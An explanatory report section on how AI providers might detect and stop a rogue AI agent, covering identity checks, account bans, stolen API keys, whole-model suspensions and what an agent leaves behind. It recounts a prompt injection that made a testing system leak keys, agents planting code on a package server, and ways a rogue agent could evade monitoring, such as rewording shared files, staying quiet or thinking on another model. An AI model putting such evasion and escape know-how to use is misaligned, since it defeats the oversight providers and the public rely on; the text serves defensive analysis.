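Identity checks inconvenience honest users, reduce their privacy and sometimes exclude them. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told users to expect "to have to prove your citizenship" to use the company's models. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* quotes Ball calling the move "cartoonish". People without a passport, or with a good reason to stay anonymous, would lose access as well as fraudsters.

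### Account bans

Bans are the most common serious measure. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. The total number of bans was higher, but the analysis covered only cases with enough detail to study. Neither figure gives a success rate, because we don't know how many malicious users went unnoticed.

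A ban blocks one account, but the user often has another. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They bought access from proxy services, which resell it to people the provider would turn away. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

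Smaller operations also return after being banned. After Anthropic's bans in May 2026, the people behind the platform for virologists regained access within days, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a propaganda operation, probably Russian, returned after OpenAI had banned it.

Bans work much faster when the provider can link a group's accounts. Suppose a group of agents has 20 accounts and the provider bans 10% of them each day. The group has to open two new accounts a day to stay the same size. If it can't open any, it loses half of them within a week and has about one left after a month. But if the provider works out that all 20 belong together, it can close them all on the same day with a single decision.

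Whether the group can keep replacing banned accounts depends on the price of new ones. Listings on RentAHuman offered $12–15 for a new Gmail account and $150 for a verified financial account. If accounts with an AI provider cost about the same, replacing two a day would cost roughly $30 at the lower price and $300 at the higher, which is more than twice the $130 a day that the agent in the earlier cost example had to earn. Identity checks and bans therefore reinforce each other, since frequent bans are expensive for the group only when new accounts are expensive to buy.

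Providers can link accounts through small details. Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing led Anthropic to connect accounts used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time.

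A wider ban can affect more innocent people. Some customers of a proxy network know they are breaking the rules, but others may think they are buying from an authorised reseller. A provider could also mistakenly link two legitimate businesses and close both their accounts, and a business whose products depend on the model might not survive a long appeal.

### Stolen access

Bans are harder to apply when the account belongs to a victim. Members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole API keys from companies they had broken into, and one member used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software found keys that people had left exposed, checked that they worked and switched between them, so its requests blended in with those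 of the rightful owners.

Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives the thief something to sell, free use of the model, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. All three would be useful to a rogue agent, and these cases show that a stolen key can keep working for weeks.

Companies that build products on AI models hold some of the most valuable keys. The Russian-speaking criminal who automated identity checks hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed its keys for several providers' models. The criminal then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. According to Anthropic, the thieves in these cases took the keys from its customers and never got into its own systems.

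There is also a market for stolen access, but buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. A rogue agent that bought access from a group like this could lose its accounts and get a worse model than it had paid for.

The rightful owner of a stolen key can cancel it immediately and, unlike the provider, knows which requests are genuine. But this only helps if the owner checks its usage. A company that spends $50,000 a month on a model may not notice an extra $125 a day of usage by the agent in the earlier cost example, which would add only about 7.5% to the bill.

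### Suspending a whole model

When a provider can't separate dangerous users from the rest, it can withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026, though to comply with a government order and not because of a rogue agent. On 12 June it received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5, launched three days earlier, and Mythos 5. The Week (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

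The technical part of the shutdown was quick. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* gives the time of the letter as 5:21 pm. By late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables flagship AI models after US govt orders*. So resale through a cloud company doesn't necessarily prevent a full shutdown, at least when that company cooperates.

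Deciding to suspend the models was much harder. The Hacker News (2026) cites a report that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give forbidden information that could help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem and putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports the company's argument that a narrow potential flaw didn't justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of users. Siddiqui's *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (2026) mentions other reports that attribute the order to worries about a South Korean partner's alleged ties to China.

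Whichever account is right, a provider that suspected one of its customers was a rogue agent would face a similar choice. Suspending the model would cause a certain, immediate loss to prevent an uncertain harm. In the June case, both models were still offline a week later. Some customers asked for refunds, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the security industry, which had been using the models to find and fix software flaws. A long suspension could therefore leave other systems less well defended while the provider looked for the agent.

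Before shutting down a model, providers also have to consider competitors and precedent. Customers who lose a model for a week may move to another company and stay there. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cites estimates that OpenAI plans to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, against about $20 billion in current annual revenue. That gap gives OpenAI a strong incentive to keep selling. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Users who are attached to a model may also protest, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

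Suspending one model may not stop the agent. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June suspension, so an agent on Fable 5 could have switched to an Opus model by changing one setting. To be sure of stopping it, Anthropic would have had to withdraw every model good enough for the agent's purposes, which would have cost far more.

A provider has fewer reasons to hesitate before shutting down a model that only its own staff use. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the internal model responsible and its close relatives without having to consult any customers. It also paused one kind of training for the models it was preparing to release, and said in late August that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. It eventually wants its monitoring system to shut down the most severe cases automatically.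 This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then stop valuable work, so the company will probably want very accurate monitors first.

### Whether an agent is easier to catch than a criminal

A hosted agent reveals more of its thinking to the provider than a human criminal does. The propagandists in the Central African Republic did most of their planning before they typed anything into Claude. An agent plans by running its model, so all its plans pass through the provider's servers unless it does some of its thinking on another model. It also has to keep sending requests for as long as it wants to act. Sustained activity exposed the spies of 2025, but they could have stopped sending requests for a month and carried on by hand.

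Copies of an agent may also be easy to link. They start from the same instructions and notes, which the scaffold sends to the model at every step. Twenty accounts that keep sending the same unusual 5,000 words would stand out to a provider that compared them. The copies could reword their files, but they would have to know that the provider was looking for matching text.

In other respects an agent would be harder to catch. The largest enforcement cases involved millions of repetitive requests, whereas the agent in the earlier cost example sends about 400 a day. Many of the bans also depended on geography. Anthropic banned two of the toxin researchers' accounts for evading its regional restrictions, not for the research. A rogue agent using the account of an honest company in Ohio would not break those restrictions.

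Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous attackers often used techniques that were ordinary in number and type. They differed from other attackers in how they connected the steps so that AI could carry out a whole operation. A provider looking for that pattern will also find it in many legitimate customers, because coding agents are designed to connect steps.

An agent that earns money lawfully and asks for nothing dangerous might therefore escape all these measures for a long time. It would be much easier to catch when it needed to do something conspicuous, such as breaking into a system or opening many accounts in a week. The record of human misuse is a fair guide to those moments but a poor one to the quiet periods between them.

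### What remains after the model stops

Even a perfectly timed shutdown does not remove the agent's other possessions, and the provider seldom can, because they are on other people's systems.

| What remains | What it can still do | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for servers already on automatic renewal, or fund a successor | Banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Outside accounts | Give a successor a ready-made identity | The platforms that host them |
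| Running code | Repeat fixed actions, such as copying data every night | Cloud hosts, the machine's owner |
| Compromised machines | Let in anyone who has the password | The victims, with help from security firms |
| Human helpers | Continue a job, or restart the agent | Employers, hiring sites, police |
| Files and notes | Tell another model how to continue | Whoever stores them |

Attackers can also plant code that runs later. During the July attack, agents replaced a trusted program image on OpenAI's package server with one they controlled. If OpenAI's test system had later started a new machine from that image, it would have run the agents' code, even if the agents had stopped by then. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The French-speaking hacktivist similarly corrupted one victim's backups, so that restoring the site after a clean-up would have infected it again.

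Other programs lose much of their value without a model. A Russian espionage group had connected Claude to its malware in a loop that checked whether security products could detect the malware and rebuilt it until they couldn't. Anthropic's intervention would have stopped the rebuilding, at least until the group connected another model, so each new detection by a security company would again have delayed the group. The intervention would not have removed the malware from computers already infected.

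Files are the most useful thing an agent can leave for a successor. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude kept organised notes on the passwords it had stolen, the weaknesses it had found and the progress of each attack. Those notes let different operators take over, and Anthropic thinks the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the accounts didn't delete the notes or cut off the access. Another model could read the same files, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse its models already use different models at different stages of their work.

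Some possible successors have no provider that can be asked to intervene. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose own labels describe them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and many of these models are probably small or rarely used. But Hugging Face can only remove them from its site, not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

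Cleaning up after an agent therefore requires companies to cooperate. In the dating app case, Anthropic banned the accounts, told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their review processes, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio was using. The studio had also hired real people to make video calls to its victims. AI companies can't ban those people, who could have continued with another model writing the messages.

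Police can seize servers and arrest the people involved, but they work slowly and need a suspect within reach. They also need someone to tell them that the separate parts of the operation belong to one agent. The provider is usually best placed to do this, because its logs may show the agent using each part. If the provider has agreed not to keep the customer's text, or closes the account without investigating, that information may be lost while the rest of the operation keeps running.
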